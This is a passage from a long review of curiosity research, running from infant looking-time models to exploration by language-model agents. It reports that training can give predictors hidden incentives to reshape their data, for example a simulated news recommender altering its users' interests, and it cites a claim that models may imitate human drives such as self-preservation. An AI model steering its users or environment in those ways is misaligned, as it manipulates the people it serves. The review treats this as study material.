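5. It compares this with a constant, $c$, that represents what it would learn by looking at something else. The probability that it keeps looking is

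$$P(\text{stay}) = \frac{e^{EIG}}{e^{EIG}+e^{c}}$$

6. It repeats the process until it looks away. The number of glimpses stands for looking time.

A simpler case with one number instead of three shows why looking declines. Suppose the error in each glimpse is as large as the infant's initial uncertainty about the picture. After $n$ glimpses, the expected gain from another is

$$EIG_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{n+2}{n+1}$$

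The expected information gain is 0.50 bits for the first glimpse, 0.29 for the second, 0.21 for the third and 0.07 for the tenth, so the infant becomes steadily more likely to look away. When a different animal appears, its numbers are some way from the average the infant has learned, so she has to revise the concept and further glimpses become informative again. Expected gain never rises while the same picture stays in view, so this learner should show a novelty preference after long exposure and no familiarity preference after short exposure.

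### Testing the model on infants and adults

Raz and colleagues added a third group to their experiment with animated animals, for a total of 103 infants. Before the test, one group had seen the animal 0, 4 or 8 times, the second 1, 3 or 9 times, and the third 2, 4 or 6 times. Infants looked steadily less at the familiar animal the more often they had seen it, and they never looked reliably longer at it than at a new one. Another 470 adults, who pressed a key when they wanted to move on, showed the same pattern.

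The team then varied the rule by which the simulated infant decides whether to keep looking, using expected information gain, the gain from the latest glimpse, or the latest glimpse's surprisal. The two kinds of gain fitted the data about equally well. Surprisal fitted worst for both infants and adults, mainly because it mispredicted their looking at familiar pictures. This is probably because a noisy glimpse stays somewhat unpredictable however well the learner knows the picture, so surprisal never falls to zero. An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching a noisy television for the same reason.

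Removing the noise from the model or replacing its decision rule with random choices made the fit much worse. The model fitted the infants' data best when its estimate of its own perceptual noise was set higher than an adult's.

In the second experiment, 123 infants saw one animal eight or nine times, then saw either the same animal again or something that differed from it to varying degrees. Infants shown two of the same animal, or a fruit or vegetable, looked about 40 per cent longer than infants shown the familiar animal again. Those shown a different animal looked about 20 per cent longer, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Turning the familiar animal to face the other way made no reliable difference. An account in which infants respond to the degree of change fitted the data better than one in which they respond equally to every change (p = 0.031).

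RANCH predicted most of this with the settings that had worked best in the first experiment. Its predictions explained 66 per cent of the variation in the infants' data and 72 per cent in the adults'. But it predicted a stronger reaction to a new animal than to a second copy of the old one, and infants showed the opposite. Infants may notice the change in number itself, whereas the model measures only how different the two images look.

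Results for the different animal were also inconsistent. Infants tested over video calls looked longer at it (p = 0.04), but those tested through an unsupervised website did not (p = 0.65). The researchers had planned to use this comparison to check the quality of their data. They reported the website group anyway and said that this departed from their plan.

### How much RANCH explains

The journal's reviewers objected that the study never tested RANCH against a formal version of a rival theory. Raz and colleagues replied that the rival theories are not specific enough. They had spent considerable time trying to build a Goldilocks model that could work from images, but it had too many free parameters, including the exact shape of the curve. They could only sketch its prediction that a preference for either the new picture or the familiar one should grow with exposure and then shrink. The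 data did not show this pattern, but the Goldilocks account could still hold if the preference peaks after more than nine showings.

RANCH is the best quantitative account of these experiments partly because it is the only one that makes quantitative predictions. Comparing versions of RANCH with each other is more informative, because they differed only in their decision rules.

A reviewer also asked whether any situation could distinguish expected gain from the gain of the latest glimpse, since the two had fitted equally well. The researchers agreed that one probably exists but left it to future work. The sequence of As and Bs might work. The final B in AAAAB gives 0.49 bits, while the final A in AAAAA gives 0.02, so an infant who follows the gain she has just received should be much more likely to keep watching after AAAAB, whereas one who follows expected gain should be almost equally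 likely to keep watching after either.

The reviewers also worried that the model had so many parts that nobody could tell which one was responsible when a prediction failed. Raz and colleagues answered that the image network added no parameters fitted to the data, and that other networks placed the pictures at similar distances from each other. However, they had to scale down the network's values to keep them within the range their program could handle. Without this step, the model predicted longer looking at familiar animals than at new ones in the first experiment. The second experiment required even more scaling. The scaling may be only a numerical fix, but it qualifies the claim that the model carried over to new pictures without adjustment.

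The model covers only repeated pictures. One reviewer pointed out that a stream of invented words has a structure that takes longer to learn, and that a familiarity preference might be more likely there. The researchers agreed and added the word "visual" to their title. Even among pictures, the results may not generalize. An earlier set of pictures had produced no reliable habituation and no preference for either familiar or novel pictures, so the team switched to pictures of more appealing animals.

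### Information that will be useful later

Information gain measures how much a learner finds out, but not whether the learner will need that knowledge. Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue that future need can explain why people sometimes prefer new things and sometimes things they already partly know.

They imagine an agent that will come across some things again, and will earn a reward each time if it knows the right response. It doesn't have time to study everything. If $p_k$ is the probability that thing $k$ comes up next, and $c_k$ is the agent's confidence that it would respond correctly, then the value of everything it knows is

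$$V = \sum_k p_k c_k$$

Confidence grows with the number of exposures $h_k$, quickly at first and then more slowly:

$$c_k = 1 - e^{-\gamma h_k}$$

The learning rate $\gamma$ is higher for things that are easier to learn. Dubey and Griffiths define curiosity about a thing as the rate at which more exposure to it would increase $V$:

$$\Omega_k = \gamma\,p_k\,e^{-\gamma h_k}$$

If everything is equally likely to come up, the agent prefers novelty: its curiosity is highest for things it has never seen and falls with exposure. If instead things the agent has seen more often are more likely to return, so that $p_k$ is proportional to $h_k$, curiosity is proportional to $h_k e^{-\gamma h_k}$, which rises and then falls. It peaks at $h_k = 1/\gamma$, when the agent is 63 per cent confident. With a learning rate $\gamma$ of 0.25, the peak comes after four exposures.

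Their example is a San Francisco resident who normally wants to know about the weather there, not in Kakamega, Kenya. If she takes a job in Kakamega, her past becomes a poor guide to what she will need to know, and the unfamiliar town becomes more interesting to her than San Francisco.

They tested this on adults recruited online and included 253 of them in the analysis. Each person read 40 trivia questions and rated how likely they were to know each answer. They could then see any answer they liked, but had to wait ten seconds for each one. At the end, they were asked ten of the questions again and earned eight cents for each correct answer. One group knew that questions they had felt confident about were more likely to be asked again. The other group knew that the ten would be chosen at random.

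The first group most often chose to see answers they were moderately confident about. The more confident the second group was about an answer, the less interested they were in seeing it. Both groups had the same questions and procedure, so the difference must come from what people expected to need.

In a second experiment, people had three puzzles to solve by guessing key sequences of one, three or six presses. After a little practice, they made most of their guesses on the medium puzzle. They moved to the hardest one if they had practised more, or if they knew it had an 80 per cent chance of appearing in the paid round.

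The participants expected to be paid for the answers they sought. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately don't distinguish this kind of curiosity from curiosity for its own sake, so the experiments show that usefulness can shape what people explore, but not that usefulness is all they want. The experiments also provide little direct evidence about infants, who aren't told what will reappear.

### Need times gain

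Karni and colleagues apply the same reasoning to infants. They multiply the information an infant could gain about a stimulus by her need for that information, which depends on how often she should expect to encounter the stimulus again. The gain falls as she learns, while the need rises with each encounter because a stimulus that has appeared often will probably appear again.

To see how this could produce a familiarity preference, suppose ten pictures are possible and the infant gives each of them one imaginary appearance to start with. After she has seen one picture $n$ times and none of the others, her need for it is

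$$\text{need} = \frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

Karni and colleagues first use a rough approximation of information gain that shrinks with the square root of the number of encounters. The table compares this with a gain that falls faster.

| Times seen | Need | Value if gain is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ | Value if gain is $1/(n+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
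| 99 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

With the slower decline, the picture's value rises until the infant has seen it eight times and then falls, whereas with the faster decline it only falls. Need therefore produces a familiarity preference only if it rises faster than gain shrinks.

The faster decline is closer to how information gain usually behaves. The square root describes the uncertainty left after $n$ observations, whereas the information from one more observation shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. If we replace the stand-in with the gain from the noisy glimpses above, with one glimpse per showing, the value rises from 0.050 to 0.053 after one showing and falls below its starting point by the third. Such a small familiarity preference would be almost impossible to detect in infants.

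The full model calculates both parts more carefully. A stimulus is a list of ten features that are each on or off, and gain is the expected KL divergence summed over those features. Karni and colleagues then take its logarithm to make it comparable with need. This compresses large gains more than small ones, so it probably prolongs the rise in value. For need, they use a formula that allows for stimuli the infant has never seen:

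$$\text{need}_k = \frac{\varphi_k}{\sum_j \varphi_j + \alpha}$$

Here $\varphi_k$ counts past encounters with stimulus $k$, weighting recent ones slightly more, and a larger $\alpha$ means the infant expects more new things. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the infant has seen only one stimulus, the need for that stimulus is about one half after one encounter and about eight ninths after eight.

Karni and colleagues' most consequential assumption is that the new picture's value stays constant while the familiar picture's value rises and falls. In the example with ten pictures and the slower decline, if that constant value is 0.10, the infant's preference for the familiar picture lasts until she has seen it 80 times. If only four pictures were possible, the preference would last for eight showings.

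But each time the familiar picture appears, the others become less likely to be next. By the same formula, the infant's need for a picture she has never seen is $1/(n+10)$, which falls from 0.10 to 0.06 after eight showings of the familiar one. The new picture's gain is 1, so its value is also $1/(n+10)$. The familiar picture's value is $\sqrt{n+1}/(n+10)$, which is higher from the first showing on. The infant would therefore keep preferring the familiar picture, and the model would not produce the novelty preference it was meant to explain.

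A constant makes sense in RANCH, where the alternative to looking at a picture is looking at the rest of the room, but it is harder to defend when the alternative is another picture. Infants in these experiments may well expect new pictures to keep coming, but that doesn't make any particular picture likely to return.

The model also offers an explanation of why three-month-olds go back to preferring a familiar stimulus after a month. As the memory fades, need falls because the stimulus has stopped appearing, but gain recovers because the infant has something to learn about it again. The preference returns only if gain recovers before need falls too far. The effect of age is harder to explain, because older infants might be expected to look further ahead and to distinguish more kinds of thing, and in this model both would slow the change to novelty preference. Karni and colleagues suppose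 that faster learning outweighs these two effects.

They also make clear that information gain is a substitute for a full account, which would calculate how each piece of information leads to better decisions and more reward. They assume instead that infants treat learning as worthwhile in itself, at least for things that are likely to return, because this is a good approximation. If they are right, an infant could seem to want information for its own sake even though the tendency exists because information is generally useful.

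### Surprisal, encounters and exposure

Several of these theories predict an inverted U, but they use different variables for the horizontal axis. Kidd and colleagues use the surprisal of a single event, while Dubey and Griffiths, and Karni and colleagues, use the number of encounters. Hunter and Ames focused on an infant's total exposure time to a stimulus, which the *ManyBabies 5* experiment varies by letting infants look at one picture for longer or shorter periods.

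These can come apart even when an infant has seen the same toy for the same length of time:

| What the infant has seen | Encounters | Total exposure | Surprisal of the toy's next appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy in all 10 openings of a box, 1 second each | 10 | 10 seconds | 0.13 bits |
| Toy in 10 of 20 openings, 1 second each | 10 | 10 seconds | 1.00 bit |
| Toy in all 5 openings, 2 seconds each | 5 | 10 seconds | 0.22 bits |
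| Toy in a single opening of 10 seconds | 1 | 10 seconds | 0.58 bits |

Karni and colleagues treat the Goldilocks effect as support for their model, arguing that toys that appear more often are more familiar. In one sentence they state the finding backwards, writing that infants keep looking at the rarest and most common events, although the curve they reproduce has the right shape. A larger problem is that Kidd and colleagues related looking away to the surprisal of each event, not to how often a toy had appeared. In the top two rows of the table, the infant has seen the toy ten times, but its next appearance is much more surprising in one row than in the other. Some of the events in Kidd and colleagues' experiment were also empty boxes, with no toy to become familiar with.

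The model's other evidence of a rise and fall in preference comes from Roder, Bushnell and Sasseville, who followed infants individually. They repeatedly showed each infant a familiar picture beside a different new one, so encounters and exposure increased together. They then aligned the infants' results at the point where each began to prefer novelty consistently, and examined the trials before it. Even if an infant chose at random, the trial just before her first run of novelty choices could not be a novelty choice, or the run would have started earlier. The method therefore produces some apparent preference for the familiar, which weakens the evidence.

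The experiment by Raz and colleagues tests more directly the idea that encounters matter. Curtains opened before each showing of the animal and closed after it, so that infants would see each showing as a separate appearance. Need should have grown with each appearance, yet infants showed no familiarity preference after one, two, three, four or six appearances. Karni and colleagues reply that infants' looking is so variable that the study might have missed a brief preference.

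Each showing in that experiment also added to the infant's total exposure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of showings from that of total exposure. Karni and colleagues propose changing the spacing of encounters while keeping exposure constant. One group of infants might see a picture ten times for a second each, and another might see it once for ten seconds. If need matters, a familiarity preference should last longer in the first group. If infants follow only the information left in the picture, neither group should show a familiarity preference.

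## 2020–2026: Do predictors and language-model agents choose what they will see?

An infant who has learned what she can from a picture can look away, but a language model in training can't choose what it sees. Engineers assemble a large body of text, and the model predicts it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model never practises choosing what to read, so if it later seeks out new things as an agent, it must have acquired that habit some other way.

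### Why a fixed text creates no pressure

Suppose a predictor's outputs influence which data turn up, so that the data $y$ follow a distribution $D_\theta$ that depends on the model's parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(\theta,y)$ is the loss, the gradient of the average loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_\theta}\left[\ell(\theta,y)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,y)\right]}_{\text{better predictions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log D_\theta(y)\right]}_{\text{different data}}$$

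Following the "better predictions" term improves the model's forecasts of the data as they are, while following the "different data" term makes data the model predicts badly less common. When the text is fixed, $D$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the "different data" term is zero.

Suppose half of a model's training text is a children's story, which it predicts with an average loss of 1 bit per token, and the other half is random digits, with an average loss of 3.3 bits each. A reader could skip the digits to avoid surprise, or skip the story to find more of it. The model cannot skip either, however its parameters change. Further training can only improve its predictions of the story, because 3.3 bits is already the lowest possible average loss for random digits. Engineers, not the model, decide whether to remove the digits from the next version of the text.

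After training, the model can write, and each token it writes becomes part of what it reads next. If it samples tokens according to its own probabilities, it still has no preference for predictable text, because it will continue a page of random digits with more random digits. A setting called temperature, $T$, can change this. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If $T$ is 0.5 and there are only two possible tokens, a token with a probability of 90 per cent comes up 98.8 per cent of the time. Low temperatures therefore make the text more predictable, but an engineer sets the temperature.

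### Imitating curious people

A model can still learn to behave like a curious person. Suppose its training text includes 100 stories in which a visitor to an old house finds an unmarked door, and in 80 of them the visitor opens it. The model learns to give "opens it" a probability of about 80 per cent. If engineers then let the model control a robot in a similar house, it may open most of the unmarked doors. If the stories had been about night watchmen who walk past such doors, training on the same loss would have produced a robot that leaves them shut.

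*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an entry in a contest on designing AI systems that accept correction, argues that a predictor can write text in which a character pursues a goal without having that goal itself. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts the next token, so a character's later success does not reduce the loss.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring. It suggests that a model trained to imitate what people write may also come to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, in ways that nobody specified or controls. Curiosity could be another such drive. The two works largely agree about what the loss rewards but disagree about how much an imitated drive matters once the model acts. An agent that opens every unmarked door because curious people do is still exploring. But if it is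 only imitating them, it should stop when its instructions cast it as an incurious night watchman.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Some predictors affect what they predict. For example, a program might publish the probability that a town's shop will run out of flour that day. If the forecast is below 70 per cent, people shop as usual and the flour runs out half the time. If it is 70 per cent or higher, people rush to the shop and the flour runs out 95 per cent of the time.

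| Published forecast | Days on which flour runs out | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.03 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.42 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.29 |

Forecasts of 50 and 95 per cent are both fixed points, meaning that each matches what happens after people read it. The program's starting forecast determines which one ordinary training reaches. If it starts at 60 per cent, the flour runs out on half the days, so training lowers the forecast to 50. If it starts at 80 per cent, it ends up at 95.

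The program at 50 per cent stays there, although publishing 80 per cent would give it a lower loss despite being wrong. Training compares its forecasts with what happened, not with what would have happened after a different forecast. Training therefore follows the "better predictions" term of the gradient and ignores the "different data" term.

Selection between programs can restore the missing term. Suppose engineers run copies of the program in 20 similar towns, some starting with a forecast of 60 per cent and others with 80, and after a month keep the copies with the lowest loss. They will unintentionally keep the ones that cause panic buying. Full shelves could produce an equally low loss. If a forecast of 5 per cent made people so relaxed that the flour ran out on only 5 per cent of days, the loss would also be 0.29 bits.

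This selection favours a predictable world, so it works against novelty. It resembles the dark-room problem, except that the predictor makes its surroundings more predictable instead of moving somewhere already predictable.

### Hidden incentives to change the data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners take such opportunities. They say an incentive exists if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance, and they call it hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there.

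In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each centred on zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would be exactly zero at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number and removes the next step's error on the second. This lowers the total expected error if the second number's variance is above 0.25.

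Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made this trade. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Although the loss was the same, these learners often made the trade, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

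The other test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Whatever it did last time, defecting earns it half a point more now than cooperating. But an agent that always defects loses half a point every round, while one that always cooperates breaks even. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to count only the current reward, so they should have defected, but with population-based training they often cooperated.

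The agents may cooperate partly because learners are selected on their scores over several rounds, long enough for the benefits of cooperation to appear. This can't be the only reason, because some agents cooperated even when selection took place after every round. Agents usually repeat their previous move, so those cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, and they score well for that reason. The same correlation misled agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, even though there was no selection between learners. In three of five runs, these agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

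Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that learned to predict which article a user would click. Showing someone an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With population-based training, the service's accuracy improved faster, but its users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Among learners less than about 60 per cent accurate, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. It caused more change only among the better predictors.

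Moving learners between copies of the environment should remove their incentive to make their surroundings more predictable, because the next learner would get the benefit. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

These results show that the loss alone doesn't determine whether a predictor will change the data it sees. They don't show how often predictors get the opportunity in practice, because the researchers built it into every environment. A company that retrained a forecaster on data its forecasts had influenced, and kept whichever version scored best, would be applying the kind of selection that caused the problem in these experiments.

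### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues want to remove this selection. Their "disinterested" predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence. It could forecast the effects of its own answers but would have no preference among them.

To achieve this, they propose "consequence-invariant training". The deployed model's answers never generate its training data, and the results of those answers never influence which future predictors the developers keep. In the flour example, the engineers would not be allowed to choose a program on the grounds that its forecasts had come true in the towns that read them.

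This would remove the pressure towards 95 per cent, but it doesn't determine which forecast to publish, because 50 and 95 per cent are both honest. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* sets the problem aside by assuming an ideal predictor that never has to choose between equally valid answers. We could avoid the problem by asking how often the flour would run out if nobody saw the forecast. The only answer is then 50 per cent, though it is less useful to someone deciding whether to publish.

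A disinterested predictor would have no curiosity either. Bengio and colleagues would put any agency a task needs, including the kind that creative thought requires, into separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor would check what that code does. An interest in new information would then be visible in the code, much like the intrinsic rewards engineers gave earlier agents. They offer two semi-formal arguments that such a predictor would be accurate and safe. It is harder to say whether training on human writing could meet their conditions, since they think such writing teaches human drives.

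### Early tests of exploration

Language models that work as agents choose some of what they see, for example by opening files or trying moves in a game. A model can be good at exploring without preferring to explore. Most experiments tell the model to discover something, so they measure ability rather than preference.

Early results were poor. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divided the reward an agent missed into reward it never discovered and reward it discovered but failed to collect. Of the 11 models tested, only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro discovered more reward than an agent acting at random. Even for Mistral Large, most of the missed reward was reward it had discovered but failed to collect.

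In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) also tested the two skills separately. All the models did worse than a simple linear regression at choosing the best action from past results. But they were useful for exploring when there were many possible actions with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest sensible ones to try. A model can use what it learned from its training text to rule out most of the possibilities, which a method that only counts past attempts can't do.

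*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) is the fullest of these early comparisons with people. It compared four models with 29,493 human players of *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and can eventually make 720 elements, but only about one possible pair in 75 produces anything. This table shows how many elements the models and people discovered on average in up to 500 attempts.

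| Player | Elements discovered |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small version | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, large version | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

Pan and colleagues used two scores to explain which elements each player chose. Uncertainty is high for elements the player has seldom used:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e+1}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of attempts so far and $t_e$ is how many of them used element $e$. After 100 attempts, an element the player has never used scores 2.1, and one used 20 times scores 0.5. The other score, empowerment, estimates how many further discoveries an element could lead to. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" leads to one.

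People considered both how seldom they had used an element and its empowerment. The weaker models mostly chose elements they had seldom used and gave almost no weight to empowerment. They tried new things, but much of what they tried was unproductive. Raising the temperature strengthened their preference for seldom-used elements but had no reliable effect on the weight they gave empowerment. OpenAI's o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, gave both factors more weight than people did.

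The title refers to measurements inside the large version of Llama 3.1. The model represented uncertainty most clearly in layer 2, and empowerment only in layer 72. Activity in layer 1 best predicted the model's choice. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model chooses before it has computed which elements are promising.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. When the researchers switched off the component most closely related to empowerment, the model gave empowerment even less weight, so late layers must still affect the choice. Switching off the component related to uncertainty made most of the model's moves invalid, so it probably does something more basic than tracking novelty. Extra reasoning may well explain why o1 did so much better, but the researchers couldn't examine o1's internal activity. O1 may also have remembered some combinations from lists players have published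 online.

### What reinforcement does to variety

After learning to predict text, most models that work as agents also go through reinforcement learning on tasks, which can reduce the variety of things they try. Engineers often add a penalty to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the model originally gave to approach $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then the best policy is

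$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model tries five approaches to a problem equally often, and two of them work and earn a reward of 1. If the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.5, training raises each working approach from 20 to 42 per cent of attempts and lowers each of the others to about 6 per cent. The entropy of the model's choices falls from 2.3 to 1.8 bits. Without the penalty, the model stops using the failing approaches and may also stop using one of the working ones. If it tries one working approach slightly more often than the other, that approach receives more reward in total, so training tends to widen the gap.

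This makes the model better at the problem it trained on, but it may do worse on a new problem that needs an approach it abandoned. Engineers can counteract this with a curiosity bonus, a reward for approaches the model has rarely tried. In the example, a bonus of 0.5 for each of the three failing approaches would raise their combined share from 17 to 36 per cent of attempts. The bonus is another intrinsic reward that the designer chooses.

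The tasks may also reward exploration directly. If a model can solve a problem only by first finding out how something works, the same training will make it more likely to investigate. Whether reinforcement increases or reduces exploration therefore depends partly on the tasks.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

Engineers can also choose which tasks the agent practises. In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a small language model learned to follow instructions in a text game. It had to pick up objects, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores, and feed herbivores to carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible because something they required was missing, and only about 0.1 per cent involved carnivores.

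A separately trained copy of the language model estimated the agent's chance $C$ of achieving each goal. The system compared the current estimate with one from an earlier version:

$$ALP(g) = \left|C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\right|$$

At first it picked every goal at random. Later it picked at random 20 per cent of the time and otherwise selected goals in proportion to this difference. Because the formula ignores the sign, the agent practises a goal it is forgetting as much as one it is learning. A goal whose estimated chance of success drops from 90 to 60 per cent scores the same as one that rises from 60 to 90.

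Earlier systems usually measured progress separately for each goal or relied on experts to group the goals. With 25,000 goals, most of them impossible, an agent rarely gets enough practice at any one goal to measure its progress. MAGELLAN's estimator learns which goals are alike, so practice at growing one carnivore also updates its estimate of progress on growing another. After 500,000 attempts, the agent succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in every category. No other method did this without expert groups, although a version with expert groups learned faster.

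This is the learning-progress reward from Oudeyer's robots, applied to success at goals instead of prediction error. The agent receives a reward only for achieving a goal, and a separate program chooses the goal. The experiment shows that learning progress is a good way to choose what a language model practises, but provides no evidence that the model would choose the same way by itself.

### Games without instructions

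Exploration improved greatly during 2026. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of simple games on a coloured grid, which a player controls with a few keys or by clicking. No instructions explain what the keys do or how to win. At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all of its levels.

The score for a level depends on the number of actions $a$ that the AI agent took and the number $h$ that a fairly efficient person needed:

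$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent. The foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as the typical person, and gives later levels more weight.

| Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |
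| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% |

The March figure was the highest score when the games were released. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the GPT-5.5 score, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September score. The November scores come from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models.

Some of the early weakness came from poor memory. An agent that forgets why it took an action learns little from taking it, however willing it is to experiment. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent puzzled the company, because the model had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Scores on the public games tripled when OpenAI let its models keep their earlier reasoning and condense it as it grew. Similarly, *ARC Prize 2026*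 (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

An agent can explore well without a drive, or even learning. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that maps the states of a game and searches them systematically. With no training, it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels in a preview of the ARC-AGI-3 games, far more than the language models of the time.

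The games also give agents a reason to explore. *ARC-AGI-3* describes setting goals as partly a matter of an agent's "intrinsic drive", but the standard prompt tells the model that its goal is to win. The scoring also penalises exploration that doesn't help the agent win. If a person needs 20 actions to finish a level and an agent takes 30, because it spends ten finding out what an irrelevant object does, the agent scores 44 per cent for that level. A high score is therefore strong evidence that a model can find out what it needs to know to win, but not that it has a drive to explore beyond that.

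### How people and models explore the same games

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) looked at both how players explore and how well they perform. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and compared 144 games completed by people with 119 completed by language models. The language models had extra software that helped them keep notes, model the game or test their ideas.

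People and models gathered information about equally often. It was at least part of the purpose of 38 per cent of human actions and 42 per cent of the models' actions. The reasons differed more:

| Reason for seeking information | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring without a specific idea | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing an idea | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
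| More than one of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |

One player saw some purple objects for the first time, said they didn't know what the objects were, and clicked on them. This is close to the novelty preference that psychologists find in infants. The models explored this way much less often, which could mean they have less of an urge to try things just to see what happens.

There are other explanations. More than a third of the models' information-seeking had several purposes, and some of it may have included exploring without a specific idea. If all of it did, the models' share would be 46 per cent, slightly higher than the human share. The researchers had also told people that they needed to experiment. A language model classified the purposes from what players said or wrote, and people who are speaking may leave out an idea that a model would write down.

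The models may have needed less open-ended exploration. On average, people understood a rule of the game 91 actions after first triggering it, while the models took 24. The models also worked out 7 to 11 per cent of the rules before triggering them, compared with 4 per cent for people, which would have given them less reason to click on an object just to find out what it did.

Models still explore less well when feedback is slow and the standard of success is unclear. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the key findings. A model would behave this way if it explored only until it had an acceptable answer, or if it had a drive to explore further but couldn't tell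 which direction was promising.

### Agents without a task

Researchers can't learn what a model prefers while telling it what to achieve. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models no external task and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, it wrote a note to itself, which it read at the start of the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator.

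The agents' behaviour fell into three patterns:

- In seven runs, including all those of GPT-5 and o3, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent began by reading up on ant colonies from memory, then designed an algorithm based on them and looked for errors in its own code.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. For example, a Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, and was wrong.
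- In the other seven, including all those of Claude Opus 4.1, the agent wrote about its own nature, with topics such as identity and consciousness.

This is weak evidence of spontaneous curiosity, because the prompt described each model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The Gemini agent defined curiosity as a drive to reduce uncertainty by seeking new information, but only after the operator had told it that its purpose was to explore freely. The consistency between runs is also weak evidence, because Szeider used temperatures between 0 and 0.2 for most of the models, which makes repeated runs more alike. He thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design.

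The agents also had very little to choose from. They couldn't run code or act on the outside world, so most of what they read was their own writing. The operator was their main source of anything new. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run, and o3 sent 0.7. The agents may have sent some of those messages to get approval or conversation instead of information. No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities, which an agent with a strong desire for new information might have done.

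## What exploratory goals training could leave in an agent

The machines described so far became curious because their designers rewarded curiosity. Infants might seem to show that learning by prediction is enough. The argument from infants to machines goes roughly like this:

1. Infants learn by predicting what they will see and hear.
2. Once infants have studied something, they prefer to look at something new.
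3. They prefer it because they learn by predicting.
4. Many artificial agents also learn by predicting.
5. So those agents will come to prefer new things as well.

Step 1 is plausible, step 2 holds for infants as a group, and step 4 is true, but step 3 is weak. Habituation experiments show that infants learn and that they prefer novelty, but not that one causes the other. At least two other explanations fit the same looking times, and they have different implications for machines.

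### An evolved reward or a sensible policy

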